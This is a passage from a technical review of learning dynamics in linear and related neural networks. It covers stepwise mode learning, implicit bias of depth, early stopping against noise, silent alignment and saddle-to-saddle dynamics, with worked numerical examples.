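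They tested the prediction by training a network to reproduce its inputs, which were 1,000 points in 20 dimensions generated from five underlying factors. When the network had two weight matrices, the sum of its singular values rose in steps close to the predicted ones.

### Deep matrix factorization

The results so far fix the directions of the modes in advance. Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, showed that the exponent 2 − 2/D does not depend on this. They followed the singular values of the whole product W_D⋯W₁ under gradient flow, assuming only balanced weights and a smooth enough loss. Each singular value σ obeys

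dσ/dt = D σ^(2−2/D) g,

where g is the rate at which the loss would fall if σ grew with its directions held fixed. The directions themselves can rotate during training. With squared loss, whitened inputs and aligned weights, g is s − σ and the mode equation returns. In every case, depth speeds up large singular values relative to small ones.

This matters most when many solutions fit the data. In matrix completion, a network is trained on some entries of an unknown matrix and has to fill in the rest. Arora and colleagues used random 100 × 100 matrices of rank 5 or 10 and hidden layers of width 100, so the network could have fitted the known entries with a matrix of any higher rank. Networks of depth 2, 3 and 4 all recovered the matrix well when many entries were known. When few were known, depths 3 and 4 were clearly more accurate than depth 2, and their solutions had lower effective rank,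 a continuous measure of how many singular values matter.

An earlier conjecture held that gradient descent from small weights finds the solution with the smallest sum of singular values. The experiments contradicted it when few entries were known. The networks reached solutions with a larger sum but a lower effective rank, and this effect grew with depth.

A calculation with a single measurement shows why depth widens the gaps between singular values. Suppose one singular value is pushed α times as strongly as another, with α below 1. At D = 2, the slower value grows as the faster one raised to the power α. At D = 3 and above, it approaches a ceiling, however large the faster one becomes. The same applies to modes on the plateau, where α is the ratio of their strengths. At D = 3 the ceiling is u₀/(1 − α)³, which for α = ½ gives the eightfold growth in the example above.

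The depth-2 results also depended on the size of the starting weights. Arora and colleagues drew the weights with a standard deviation of 0.001. Halving or quartering the standard deviation moved the depth-2 solutions towards lower rank but had no visible effect at depths 3 and 4. They thought depth-2 networks might match the deeper ones, but only with starting weights far smaller than people normally use.

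### How small the start has to be

*The Implicit Bias of Depth* (Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely, 2019) quantifies this difference for two values that start equal and have different final sizes. Under its definition of (s, f)-incremental learning, the stronger value must at some moment have reached at least a fraction f of its final size while the weaker is still at or below a fraction q of its own, with f above ¾ and q below ¼. This report writes q for the paper's s because s already denotes mode strength. The definition resembles the later criterion of Nam and colleagues for separate stages, but has two adjustable fractions.

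Let r be the ratio of the stronger final value to the weaker, and let θ be the largest start that allows incremental learning, as a fraction of the weaker final value. Their theorem states that

q (q/(rf))^(1/((1−f)(r−1))) ≤ θ ≤ q (q/(rf))^((1−q)/(r−1)) for D = 2, and

q (k/(1 + k))^(D/(D−2)) ≤ θ ≤ q ((r−1)/(r−q))^(D/(D−2)) for D ≥ 3, with k = (1−f)(r−1).

The two learning times are integrals of the mode equation, and the proof requires the stronger value's time to be shorter. Replacing the remaining-error factor with its largest or smallest value makes the integrals easy to solve and gives a bound in each direction.

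At D = 2, r − 1 is in the denominator of the exponent, so the threshold falls exponentially as the two strengths approach each other. At D = 3, it is in the base, so the threshold falls only as a power of r − 1. The table uses q = 0.1 and f = 0.9, and its last column comes from solving the mode equation directly.

| Ratio r | Depth D | Bounds on θ | Exact θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2 | about 10⁻¹⁰¹ to 10⁻¹⁰ | 4 × 10⁻²¹ |
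| 1.1 | 3 | about 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁴ | 9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 2 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 0.007 | 7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 2 | 3 | 8 × 10⁻⁵ to 0.015 | 0.014 |

The bounds for D = 2 are very loose, but the logistic curve already gave the exact threshold for r = 1.1. With the weaker strength equal to 1, each of the two weights would have to start at 6 × 10⁻¹¹, which is unrealistically small, while a weight of 0.045 is enough with three matrices. When the strengths differ by a factor of two, both depths can separate the modes with small but practical starting weights.

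Greater depth does not make the separation much quicker, though. At the exact thresholds for r = 1.1, the weaker mode reaches half its final amplitude after about 24 time units for D = 2 and 21 for D = 3. The two modes' plateaus differ in length by only about a tenth, and that difference must be long enough to fit a transition of around 2 units, so the plateaus must last about 20 units. At D = 2, the plateau grows only logarithmically as the starting weights shrink, so reaching that length requires extremely small starting weights.

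These thresholds may also explain the matrix completion results. In a network of width 100, starting weights with a standard deviation of 0.001 give each layer a typical scale of 0.01. This is below the threshold of 0.045 for D = 3 but more than a hundred million times the threshold for D = 2. The comparison is rough because the modes in matrix completion interact. Standard starting weights, which give each layer a scale near 1, are too large for clear separation in this model at either depth.

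The theorem assumes a linear model with one output and non-negative coefficients. Each coefficient is a single weight raised to the power D, so all the layers share that weight. All coefficients start at the same value, and the loss is averaged over infinitely many Gaussian inputs, which stops the coefficients from interacting. Gissin and colleagues showed that full matrices follow the same equation if every layer starts as the same multiple of the identity and the target is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues. They proved a version of the theorem for gradient descent with a finite learning rate only for D = 2, because their method needs an explicit solution and deeper models have only an implicit one.

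They also ran experiments without most of these assumptions. They trained networks to recover a 50 × 50 matrix of rank 4 from fewer measurements than the matrix has entries, starting from random weights that gave singular values of about 10⁻⁴. The deeper networks still learned the singular values one at a time. But with very few measurements, the singular values already learned shifted again whenever a new one began to grow, which cannot happen when modes evolve independently.

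## Which structure in the data is learned first, 2017–2026

The examples so far took mode strengths such as 4, 2 and 1 as given. In real data, a mode is strong if its pattern recurs across many examples and helps to predict many outputs, or if the outputs it predicts are large. A network that starts from small weights learns strong modes first.

### Broad and fine distinctions

In their 2018 paper on how children acquire concepts, Saxe and colleagues trained a linear network with one hidden layer to list the properties of four living things. Each living thing has its own input unit, so C is proportional to the table of properties. The calculations below use the table itself as C.

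| Property | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common to all four | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Can move | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Can fly | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Can swim | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The modes follow from counting shared properties. Each item has three properties. It shares two of them with its closest relative and one with each of the other two items. The singular value decomposition turns these counts into four modes:

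| Mode | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose | Squared strength | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | + | + | + | + | 7 | 2.65 |
| Animal–plant | + | + | − | − | 3 | 1.73 |
| Canary–salmon | + | − | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Oak–rose | 0 | 0 | + | − | 1 | 1 |

The animal–plant mode is stronger than the canary–salmon mode because it covers more of the table. It divides all four items into animals and plants and helps to predict six properties, while the canary–salmon mode separates two items and helps to predict only flying and swimming. The squared error, summed over the table, starts at 12 and falls to 5 when the network has learned the shared mode, to 2 after the animal–plant mode, and to 0 after the last two modes.

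Saxe and colleagues' general rule for data with a regular hierarchy is that the squared strength of a distinction equals an item's total similarity to the items in its own category, including itself, minus its total similarity to the items in a sibling category. The squared strength is (3 + 2) − (1 + 1) = 3 for the distinction between animals and plants, and 3 − 2 = 1 for the distinction between canary and salmon.

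They also proved that broad distinctions are always stronger than finer ones in tree-structured data like that used in the 2013 simulations. If every node has the same large number of branches, learning time grows exponentially with depth in the tree.

### False predictions that come and go

A network that learns modes one at a time can make a mistake that no training example supports. Saxe and colleagues give the example of a network predicting that a salmon can fly. The prediction is a sum of contributions from the modes, and each contribution grows as the network learns that mode. When fully learned, the shared mode contributes 0.25, the animal–plant mode 0.25, the canary–salmon mode −0.5 and the oak–rose mode 0. The total is correctly zero, but the negative contribution comes last, so the prediction rises above zero before falling back.

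The intermediate values are averages. Once the network has learned the shared mode, it predicts 0.25 for flight for every item, since one item in four can fly. After it learns the animal–plant mode, it predicts 0.5 for animals, since one animal in two can fly, and 0 for plants. The next table gives the predictions from the logistic curves with τ = 1 and u₀ = 10⁻⁶.

| Time | Canary can fly | Salmon can fly | Oak can fly |
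|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 3.5 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| 7 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| 9 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Gradient descent reduces the total error throughout, but it can make some individual predictions worse for a while. Learning the animal–plant mode raises the squared error on whether a salmon can fly from 0.06 to 0.25, but lowers the squared error over the whole table from 5 to 2. In a single layer that starts from zero, all the contributions grow by the same factor and the prediction for the salmon stays at zero.

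Saxe and colleagues compare this with false beliefs in children, who may say that worms have bones, which they cannot have learned from experience. The model shows that such errors can arise without any false or changing information in the training data, but not that children's errors have this cause.

The order of learning also affects how the network generalizes a new fact. Suppose it learns that canaries have some new property, and training changes only the weights from the hidden layer to that property's output. The prediction for another item then depends on how similar its hidden-layer values are to the canary's. In the four-item example, a network that has learned only the shared mode extends the property fully to every item. After it also learns the animal–plant mode, it still extends the property fully to the salmon, but only at 0.21 to the oak. When training is complete, the values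 are 0.37 for the salmon and 0.14 for the oak.

### Signal before noise

Real training data also contain accidental patterns that a network can fit but that do not help with new examples. *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (Advani and Saxe, 2017) analyzes when a network fits such noise. Its basic model is a single layer with one output, trained repeatedly on a fixed set of examples whose targets come from a linear rule plus random noise.

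Let λ measure how much the training inputs vary along one of their principal directions. If the true weights have variance 1, the noise has variance 0.2, τ = 1 and training starts from zero, that direction contributes

e^(−2λt) + (0.2/λ)(1 − e^(−λt))²

to the error on new examples, before averaging over directions. The first term is the part of the rule still to be learned, and it shrinks. The second is fitted noise, and it grows to 0.2/λ. For λ = 1 the contribution falls from 1 to 0.2. For λ = 0.01 it eventually rises to 20, so learning that direction completely is far worse than ignoring it.

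Directions with small λ are also slow to learn, so stopping early avoids most of the damage. The best stopping time for a single direction is (τ/λ) ln(1 + λR), where R is the ratio of the variance of the true weights to that of the noise, here 5. This gives 1.8 for λ = 1 and 4.9 for λ = 0.01. By t = 100, the weak direction's contribution has reached about 8. All directions have to stop at the same time, but in Advani and Saxe's comparison, early stopping still came within 3 percent of the error achieved by penalizing large weights, the best possible method for this model.

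The number of examples relative to the number of weights determines whether any directions have λ close to zero but not equal to it. With random inputs and as many examples as weights, some values of λ are arbitrarily close to zero, and the error from fitting noise becomes very large. With half as many examples as weights, half the values are exactly zero and the rest lie between about 0.09 and 2.9. Training doesn't change the weights along the directions where λ = 0, so it fits no noise there. This is one reason a larger network can overfit less than a smaller one.

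The order in which directions are learned in this model depends on input variance. With one output, C has a single row and therefore only one nonzero singular value, so there are not multiple input-output modes to rank. Adding layers creates an initial plateau and multiplies the speed along every direction by a common factor, but directions with small variance are still learned last. Studying an order based on mode strength requires a model with several outputs.

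### When a signal is too weak to find

*An analytic theory of generalization dynamics and transfer learning* (Lampinen and Ganguli, 2018) studies targets generated by a linear rule with a few modes, plus independent noise in every output. The inputs are whitened, so a network started from aligned weights follows the logistic curves of the 2013 solution. However, the network fits the modes of the noisy C, which differ from those of the true rule.

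Let A be the number of outputs divided by the number of inputs, with A at most 1. In the limit of many inputs and outputs, and with noise scaled to a standard size, the noise alone produces a continuous band of mode strengths from 1 − √A to 1 + √A. Adding a true mode of strength s changes the picture only if s is greater than A^(1/4). Its strength in the data is then

√((1 + s²)(A + s²))/s,

which is above the band and also above s, because noise inflates it. At or below A^(1/4), the true mode leaves no separate trace in C. The strongest mode in the data stays at the edge of the band, and its directions have no systematic relation to the true ones.

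For A = 1, the threshold is 1, the band ends at 2 and the inflated strength is s + 1/s. The table applies the formulas to three rules with one true mode each. The learning times assume τ = 1 and u₀ = 10⁻⁶. The overlap is 1 when the fitted input and output directions match the true ones exactly and 0 when they are unrelated to them. The errors leave out the other noise modes. Predicting zero everywhere would give an error of 1.

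| True strength | Strength in the data | Overlap | Half-learning time | Error at the best amplitude | Error when fully fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.33 | 0.89 | 2.25 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| 1.5 | 2.17 | 0.56 | 3.37 | 0.69 | 1.48 |
| 0.9 | 2.00 | 0 | 3.63 | 1 | 5.94 |

When training stops at a given time, the network has learned the modes stronger than some threshold and hardly begun to learn the weaker ones. The threshold falls as training continues. At t = 3, the network has learned 99 percent of the mode with true strength 3, but only 8 percent of a noise mode at the edge of the noise band. After that it begins to fit the noise band, and the error on new examples rises while the training error keeps falling.

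The mode of strength 1.5, in the middle row, stands out from the noise, but its fitted directions are so inaccurate that learning it completely is worse than ignoring it. For A = 1, the formulas imply that a complete fit helps only when the true strength exceeds √3, about 1.73. Below that, training has to stop partway through the transition for learning the mode to help.

If several true modes have different strengths, no single stopping time suits them all. By the time the network learns a weak mode, it has already learned the strong ones at their inflated strengths. Lampinen and Ganguli therefore describe a method that does not use gradient descent. It calculates the singular values of C, sets those in the noise band to zero and shrinks each remaining value to its own best amplitude. They prove that its error is never higher than that of gradient descent with the best stopping time.

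Lampinen and Ganguli tested the theory on networks with 100 inputs, 50 hidden units and 50 outputs, using rules with one or three modes. Networks with random starting weights learned slightly later than the formula for aligned weights predicted, but reached almost exactly the predicted minimum error. With three hidden layers, the delay was much longer, but the minimum error still matched the prediction. Nonlinear networks showed the same early drops, plateau and later rise in error, although they began to overfit sooner. They suggest that a nonlinear network can fit noise by reusing strong modes it has already learned, which a linear network cannot do.

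The theory also explains why networks can take longer to fit random targets than structured ones. Suppose the rule has 100 inputs, 100 outputs and one mode of strength 3. Replacing the targets with random numbers of the same variance spreads that mode's contribution over 100 modes. The strongest mode in the data then falls from 3.33 to about 2.09, and its half-learning time rises from 2.25 to about 3.5.

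Saxe and colleagues applied the same threshold to categories, which are groups of items that tend to share a group of features. They hid a category in a large table of otherwise random features. Suppose the table has 1,000 items and 1,600 features, and a feature appears with probability 0.6 inside the category and 0.2 elsewhere. The network can then recover the category if its number of items times its number of features exceeds √(1,000 × 1,600), about 1,265. A category with 40 items and 40 features is large enough, but one with 35 of each is not.

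Lampinen and Ganguli calculated that a network can learn a task whose signal is below the threshold for learning it alone if it also trains on a strong task that depends on a similar input direction. The two tasks then contribute to the same mode, which lifts the weak signal above the threshold. If the directions differ, the strong task can interfere with the weak one.

### Stepwise learning without labels or depth

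Models with a single weight matrix can also learn in steps if their loss compares outputs with each other instead of with fixed targets. In *On the Stepwise Nature of Self-Supervised Learning*, Simon, Knutins and colleagues (2023) studied networks that learn from pairs of related inputs, such as two crops of the same photograph. The network turns each crop into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training makes the embeddings of a pair similar while keeping the numbers in the list uncorrelated, so that they do not all carry the same information.

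Their solvable model has one weight matrix W. A matrix Γ records how the features of one crop correlate with those of the other, and the loss is the squared difference between WΓWᵀ and the identity matrix. W appears twice in this product, as the two layers do in a network with one hidden layer. For an input direction with correlation γ between the crops, let p be the amount learned, from 0 to 1. With aligned starting weights,

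dp/dt = 8γp(1 − p).

This is the logistic equation again, so the most strongly correlated directions grow first. Every direction lowers the loss by the same amount, 1, unlike the modes of a linear network trained on targets. Many sets of directions give zero loss, and the order of growth determines which set the network reaches.

Simon and colleagues tested the model on 500 images from CIFAR-10, with ten embedding dimensions and starting weights of about 10⁻⁷. The loss fell in ten steps at the predicted times. They also derived, but did not fully prove, that training from generic small weights follows a particular aligned solution.

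They then trained ResNet-50, a standard deep image network, with three common self-supervised losses (Barlow Twins, SimCLR and VICReg). With small starting weights, all three produced clear steps. With ordinary starting weights and learning rates, the embedding dimensions still separated into those that had grown and those that had not, though several could grow at once. A fourth method, BYOL, did not immediately show steps.

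The theory was less successful at predicting what the deep networks learned. Even when the calculation used information from the trained network, the predicted directions covered only a little over half of the space the embeddings occupied. The evidence is therefore stronger for stepwise learning than for the directions the formula predicts.

### How concept directions form

A network's hidden layer may represent a concept as a consistent direction. For example, the difference between its representations of a square and a circle might be the same whether both shapes are red or both are blue. A simple classifier trained to separate red squares from red circles then also works on blue ones. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, solved for how this consistency changes during training. They call it abstraction and measure it by the cosine of the angle between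 the red and blue shape directions, which is 1 when the directions are parallel.

In Yang and colleagues' linear model, one mode distinguishes squares from circles and another represents the interaction of shape and colour. The interaction mode separates red squares and blue circles from blue squares and red circles, like exclusive-or. Abstraction is high when the shape mode is much larger than the interaction mode in the hidden layer. To make the equations solvable, they assume that the output weights are always optimal for the current hidden layer, and that the data are symmetric in the two values of each concept.

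While both modes are small, each grows at a rate proportional to the product of its strength in the inputs and its strength in the targets. Let ν be the strength of the interaction divided by that of shape, measured separately in the inputs and the targets. The final abstraction depends only on the product of these two ratios:

α = (1 − √(ν_input ν_target))/(1 + √(ν_input ν_target)).

If the ratios are 0.25 and 0.16 and both modes start at 0.001 in the paper's normalized units, abstraction rises from 0 to above 0.99 because the shape mode grows first. It then falls to 0.67 as the interaction mode grows. If both modes start at 0.1 instead, abstraction peaks at about 0.92. As with the flying salmon, the intermediate state is qualitatively different from both the start and the end, but here the temporary state may be the more useful one.

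When the targets list only the shape and colour, ν_target is zero and the formula gives perfect abstraction at the end of training. Richer targets may not give perfect abstraction. Yang and colleagues trained a convolutional network on images of three-dimensional shapes and found that abstraction rose and fell during training, then levelled off well below 1. Their theory for very wide nonlinear networks predicts that applying the nonlinear function weakens abstraction. Consistent with this, removing nonlinearities improved both abstraction and the transfer of simple classifiers in the image model DINOv3 and the language model Gemma 4.

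### Rare examples in generative models

In *The balance between feature learning and collapse in dynamical systems-based generative models*, Brandon, Loureiro and colleagues (2026) studied flow matching, which trains a model to move random starting points along paths that end at realistic data. Their data consisted of several clusters that had the same shape and differed mainly in frequency, with some much rarer than others.

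In a linear model with two weight matrices, the time to learn a cluster was inversely proportional to its share of the data. If three clusters make up 90, 9 and 1 percent, learning the rarest takes about 90 times as long as learning the most common. The network also learns each cluster in two steps, because moving points onto it requires a rotation, which the network learns as two separate singular modes. After the first step, the moved points' overlap with the target cluster is about 0.79, where 1 is a complete match.

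Learning time depended less strongly on a cluster's share in a nonlinear network with one hidden layer. As the smallest cluster's share varied between 4 and 16 percent, its learning time scaled as the share to the power −0.72, so halving the share made learning take about 1.65 times as long instead of twice as long. Networks trained on images of handwritten digits showed similar scaling.

If training stops early, such a model omits rare kinds of data that it could have learned with more time. Brandon and colleagues distinguish this from a permanent failure they found with a different loss, the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence. With that loss, the model could settle in a stable state with clusters missing, even when all the clusters were equally common, and longer training did not help.

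### Are simple things learned first?

Researchers often summarize these results by saying that networks learn simple or important things first. Advani and Saxe, for example, write that networks started from small weights learn simpler functions first. Lampinen and Ganguli write that deep networks learn the most important structure first, measuring importance by mode strength relative to noise. Both descriptions fit many natural data sets. For items arranged in a ring, such as the months of the year, the strongest modes vary slowly around the ring and the weaker ones vary quickly. Saxe and colleagues proved for one statistical model that when items form separate clusters, the structure a cluster's members share is stronger than the structure that distinguishes them.

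The equations contain no measure of simplicity, and small changes to the data can reverse the order of learning. Broad categories are no longer learned first if close relatives have mostly opposite features. Suppose each item's similarity is 3 with itself, −1 with its closest relative (canary with salmon, for example) and 0 with everything else. The squared strength is then 2 for the animal–plant distinction and 4 for the canary–salmon distinction, so canary and salmon are told apart first. Saxe and colleagues use this effect to explain why people sometimes learn a middle-level category such as "bird" before "animal".

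A single extra property can also change the categories. If bright colour is added to the original table as a property of the canary and the rose, the next distinction after animal–plant separates these two from the salmon and the oak, with a strength of 1.36. The salmon's properties have not changed, but no mode now separates only the canary and the salmon. The network learns part of the difference between them from the bright–dull mode, and the rest from a weaker mode that groups the canary with the oak and the salmon with the rose.

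Even the choice of units affects what the network learns first. Recording "can fly" as 3 instead of 1 adds no information to the original table, but it raises the largest mode strength to 3.45 and makes that mode mostly about the canary and its ability to fly. The network then learns that the canary can fly before it learns the difference between animals and plants. This order reduces the total error fastest because the squared loss weights errors on that property nine times as heavily.

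The model of shape and colour is a more direct test, because exclusive-or is harder for a linear classifier than either concept alone. With equal small starting values, the shape mode grows first only if the product of the two ratios ν is below 1. If the interaction in the inputs and targets is strong enough to raise the product above 1, the network learns the exclusive-or before the shape.

A mode's strength is also an unreliable guide to its usefulness. The strongest mode in the four-item table describes what all the items have in common, so it doesn't help tell them apart. In the flow-matching example, the linear model takes 90 times as long to learn the 1 percent cluster as the most common one, even though all the clusters have the same shape and the rare one may be just as important to a user.

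## From small random weights to a sequence of saddle points, 2020–2026

The learning times given so far are for aligned starting weights, but simulations with small random weights gave almost the same curves. Later work explains that this happens because random weights align by themselves while they are still too small to affect the loss. For some models, theorists could then prove that training passes close to one saddle point after another.

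### Why random weights align

Consider a network with one hidden layer and τ = 1, and let ε be the typical size of a starting weight. Hidden unit i has a vector wᵢ of incoming weights, which is a row of W₁, and a vector vᵢ of outgoing weights, which is a column of W₂. When ε is small, W₂W₁ is of order ε², so the error term is almost exactly C and the training equations become linear:

dwᵢ/dt = Cᵀvᵢ and dvᵢ/dt = Cwᵢ.

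The input correlations Σ drop out, and the hidden units do not affect each other.

For a mode of strength s, let a be the unit's incoming weight along the mode's input direction and b its outgoing weight along the output direction. Then da/dt = sb and db/dt = sa, so a + b grows as e^(st) and a − b shrinks as e^(−st), which makes the two layers match and balance each other. For example, if s = 4, a = 0.001 and b = −0.0004, both weights are about 0.016 at t = 1, although they started with opposite signs.

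The weights also turn towards the strongest mode, because its growth rate is the highest. The table shows one hidden unit whose incoming and outgoing weights all start at 0.001 along three modes of strengths 4, 2 and 1. The last column shows how far the loss has fallen from its starting value of 10.5.

| Time | Weight along s = 4 | Weight along s = 2 | Weight along s = 1 | Share of squared length along s = 4 | Fall in loss |
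|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 33% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.0074 | 0.0027 | 0.0016 | 84% | 0.002% |
| 1 | 0.055 | 0.0074 | 0.0027 | 98% | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.020 | 0.0045 | 99.7% | 6% |

By t = 1 the unit points almost entirely along the strongest mode, but the loss has hardly changed.

Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, proved a general version for random Gaussian weights. When the weights along the strongest mode reach order one, the weights along all other modes are of order ε^(1−s₂/s₁), where s₁ and s₂ are the two largest strengths. This is because the strongest mode takes time ln(1/ε)/s₁ to grow from ε to 1, during which the next mode grows by a factor of ε^(−s₂/s₁).

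For strengths 4 and 2 and ε = 0.001, the remainder is about 0.03. For strengths 1.1 and 1 it is about 0.53, so the network is learning both modes at once. Reducing the remainder to 0.1 for these closer strengths would require ε = 10⁻¹¹, which is close to the starting weight that the aligned theory requires for separate stages. Modes that tie for the largest strength grow together. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation with three equal strengths, only the plateau at the start of training remained.

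Once every hidden unit points along the same mode, both weight matrices are approximately rank one. A linear network with rank-one weights is equivalent to a network with a single hidden unit, and gradient flow preserves the rank. The weights therefore move toward the best solution available to a single hidden unit, which is a saddle in a wider network. Zhang and colleagues found similar saddles, inherited from narrower networks, in several other architectures.

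Near this saddle the error along the strongest mode is almost zero, and the rest of C drives another approximately linear phase. The next mode enters this phase with weights already larger than ε. Competition removes its weights from the combination of hidden units that the strongest mode occupies, but in other combinations they have been growing at their own rate since training began. The aligned formula therefore also predicts the later learning times well. Zhang and colleagues present the argument for later saddles as a heuristic, and their theorem covers only the linear equations near zero.

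### Silent alignment

In *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021) named the early phase "silent alignment". They studied it through the tangent kernel, a function of two inputs that measures how much a training step on one changes the network's output for the other. When the weights start small, the kernel does too.

For a network with one hidden layer, one output and whitened inputs, they found two phases. The kernel first turns towards the input direction that predicts the target, which takes a time of about 1/s regardless of ε. The loss falls only at a time of order (1/s) ln(s/ε²), and by then the kernel changes only in overall scale. The time between the two phases therefore grows without limit as ε shrinks.

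Under the final kernel, a training step changes the output twice as much along the target's input direction as along any other direction. In a network of depth D, this factor is D, so deeper networks specialize more strongly.

Silent alignment also affects the function the network finally learns. Kernel regression is a simpler method that predicts from similarities to the training examples, using a fixed measure of similarity called a kernel. If the network's kernel stops changing shape before the loss falls, training is equivalent to kernel regression with the final kernel, except in speed. The network has learned features from the data, but kernel regression could have produced the same function if given that kernel.

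Atanasov and colleagues tested this on a nonlinear network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. They trained it to tell 0s from 1s using 1,000 whitened MNIST images. The kernel aligned at about t = 50, and the loss began to fall at about t = 300. Regression with the final kernel closely matched the trained network's predictions on new images, but regression with the starting kernel did not. The researchers also saw signs of the same effect in a deep image network trained on 100 whitened CIFAR-10 images.

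With several outputs, every mode has to align before the network learns the strongest one, so the weakest mode's alignment timescale, 1/s, must be much shorter than the strongest mode's learning time. For strengths 4, 2 and 1 and u₀ = 10⁻⁶, the weakest mode aligns on a timescale of 1, while the strongest reaches half its amplitude at 1.9. The alignment and learning phases are therefore barely separated, even though the learning times of the modes are well separated from each other.

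Depth also weakens the separation. At D = 2, the directions align at a rate set by s, however small the weights are. With more layers, the time to align and the time for the loss to fall both grow as ε^(−(D−2)), so shrinking ε no longer separates them further. In simulations of linear networks with D = 3, alignment still came before the fall in loss.

Alignment begins with the first training step. Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, calculated the effect of one step in an infinitely wide linear network with one output. In each hidden layer, the matrix of similarities between examples gains a rank-one component aligned with the target. The sizes of this component in the first three hidden layers are in the ratio 1:5:14.

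Unwhitened inputs cause more trouble. The early equations contain only C, so the weights align with the modes of C, which may not be the directions of the final solution. Suppose a target depends equally on two uncorrelated inputs with variances 4 and 1. The weights first align with the direction (4, 1), then must turn 31 degrees to reach (1, 1). They turn while the loss is falling, so the alignment is no longer silent. Atanasov and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 images whitened to different degrees. The less the images were whitened, the less accurately the final kernel predicted the ReLU network's outputs, though it still did much better than the initial kernel.

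### From steps to a continuous sweep

Atanasov and colleagues wrote that they preferred transparency to rigour in their derivation for one hidden layer. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (Martin, Bach and Biroli, 2026) proved precise limits for networks that learn a very large number of modes. It assumes gradient flow, squared loss and whitened inputs. The numbers of inputs, hidden units and outputs go to infinity in fixed proportions, with fewer hidden units than inputs. A fixed fraction of the modes have nonzero strengths, spread over a continuous range bounded away from zero. W₂ starts at zero, and W₁ starts with random perpendicular rows of squared length 2ρ, so ρ measures the size of the initial weights.

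This initialization makes the training equation solvable with a formula that goes back to Fukumizu (1998). At a fixed time t, the product W₂W₁ shrinks in proportion to ρ as ρ goes to zero, but its directions approach a limit that depends only on t. By time t, training has amplified a mode of strength s by a factor of about e^(2st). With finitely many modes, the squared error in the directions of the k strongest falls at least as fast as e^(−2(s_k − s_(k+1))t). The gap between neighbouring strengths therefore controls how fast training separates their directions.

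The amplitudes become visible when ρe^(2st) reaches order one, which happens at

t = ln(1/ρ)/(2s).

At time t, the network has learned the modes with strengths above ln(1/ρ)/(2t) and almost nothing of the others, until it runs out of hidden units. For ρ = 10⁻⁶, this gives learning times of 1.7, 3.5 and 6.9 for modes of strength 4, 2 and 1. The half-learning times for an aligned start with u₀ = 10⁻⁶ were 1.9, 3.6 and 6.9, so to leading order, starting in random directions does not delay learning.

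Martin and colleagues compared the theory with gradient descent on networks with 500 inputs, 500 outputs and 375 hidden units, where 275 modes had nonzero strength. They used a learning rate of 0.001 and averaged ten runs for each value of ρ. The alignment curves for different ρ coincided when plotted against t, while the loss began to fall later for smaller ρ. The loss curves converged as ρ shrank when plotted against t/ln(1/ρ). In another set of runs, with 275 hidden units and 450 modes, learning stopped once the network had learned the 275 strongest modes.

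With a finite number of modes, the loss falls in steps from one saddle to the next as ρ goes to zero, just as it does when the weights start aligned. Martin and colleagues' simulations with 24 and 96 inputs approach this stepwise pattern. As the number of modes grows, the strengths of neighbouring modes move closer together and each plateau gets shorter, but the time needed to learn a single mode stays the same. With enough modes, the network starts learning the next mode long before it has finished the previous one.

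For example, suppose 100 modes have strengths evenly spaced between 1 and 2. The two weakest emerge about 0.005 ln(1/ρ) apart, and each takes about 2.2 time units to grow from 10 to 90 percent of its final strength. ρ would have to be about 10⁻¹⁹⁰ to separate even these two, so the loss curve is smooth at any realistic value of ρ.

The network still learns modes in order of strength when the loss curve is smooth. With infinitely many strengths spread evenly between 1 and 2 and ρ = 10⁻⁶, the limiting formula predicts that the loss starts to fall at t = 3.5, when the threshold reaches 2. At t = 4.6 the threshold is 1.5 and 34 percent of the initial loss remains. At t = 6.9 the threshold reaches 1 and the loss reaches zero. Lampinen and Ganguli had found a similar progression through the modes when training started from aligned weights. A smooth loss curve is therefore not evidence that a network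 learns all parts of a task at the same speed.

Martin and colleagues' proof requires initial weights of a special form. *Understanding Incremental Learning with Closed-form Solution to Gradient Flow on Overparamerterized Matrix* (2025) allows more general small initial weights in a symmetric model that fits a fully known matrix with a product UUᵀ. It proves that, during successive time intervals, the product stays close to the matrix's best rank-one approximation, then its best rank-two approximation, and so on. Both results rely on closed-form solutions, which are not available when part of the matrix is unknown or the network has more layers.

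### Three regimes in wide networks

In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021) explained geometrically when initial weights count as small. They considered networks of any depth D with w units in every hidden layer, drew each initial weight from a Gaussian with variance w^(−γ), and measured the distance from these weights to the nearest global minimum and to the nearest saddle as w grows.

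| Exponent | Distance to nearest minimum | Distance to nearest saddle | Training in wide networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ < 1 | shrinks as w^(−(1−γ)(D−1)/2) | grows as w^((1−γ)/2) | Lazy: no plateaus |
| γ = 1 | stays of order one | stays of order one | Plateaus of roughly constant length |
| γ > 1 | stays of order one | shrinks as w^(−(γ−1)/2) | Plateaus that lengthen with width |

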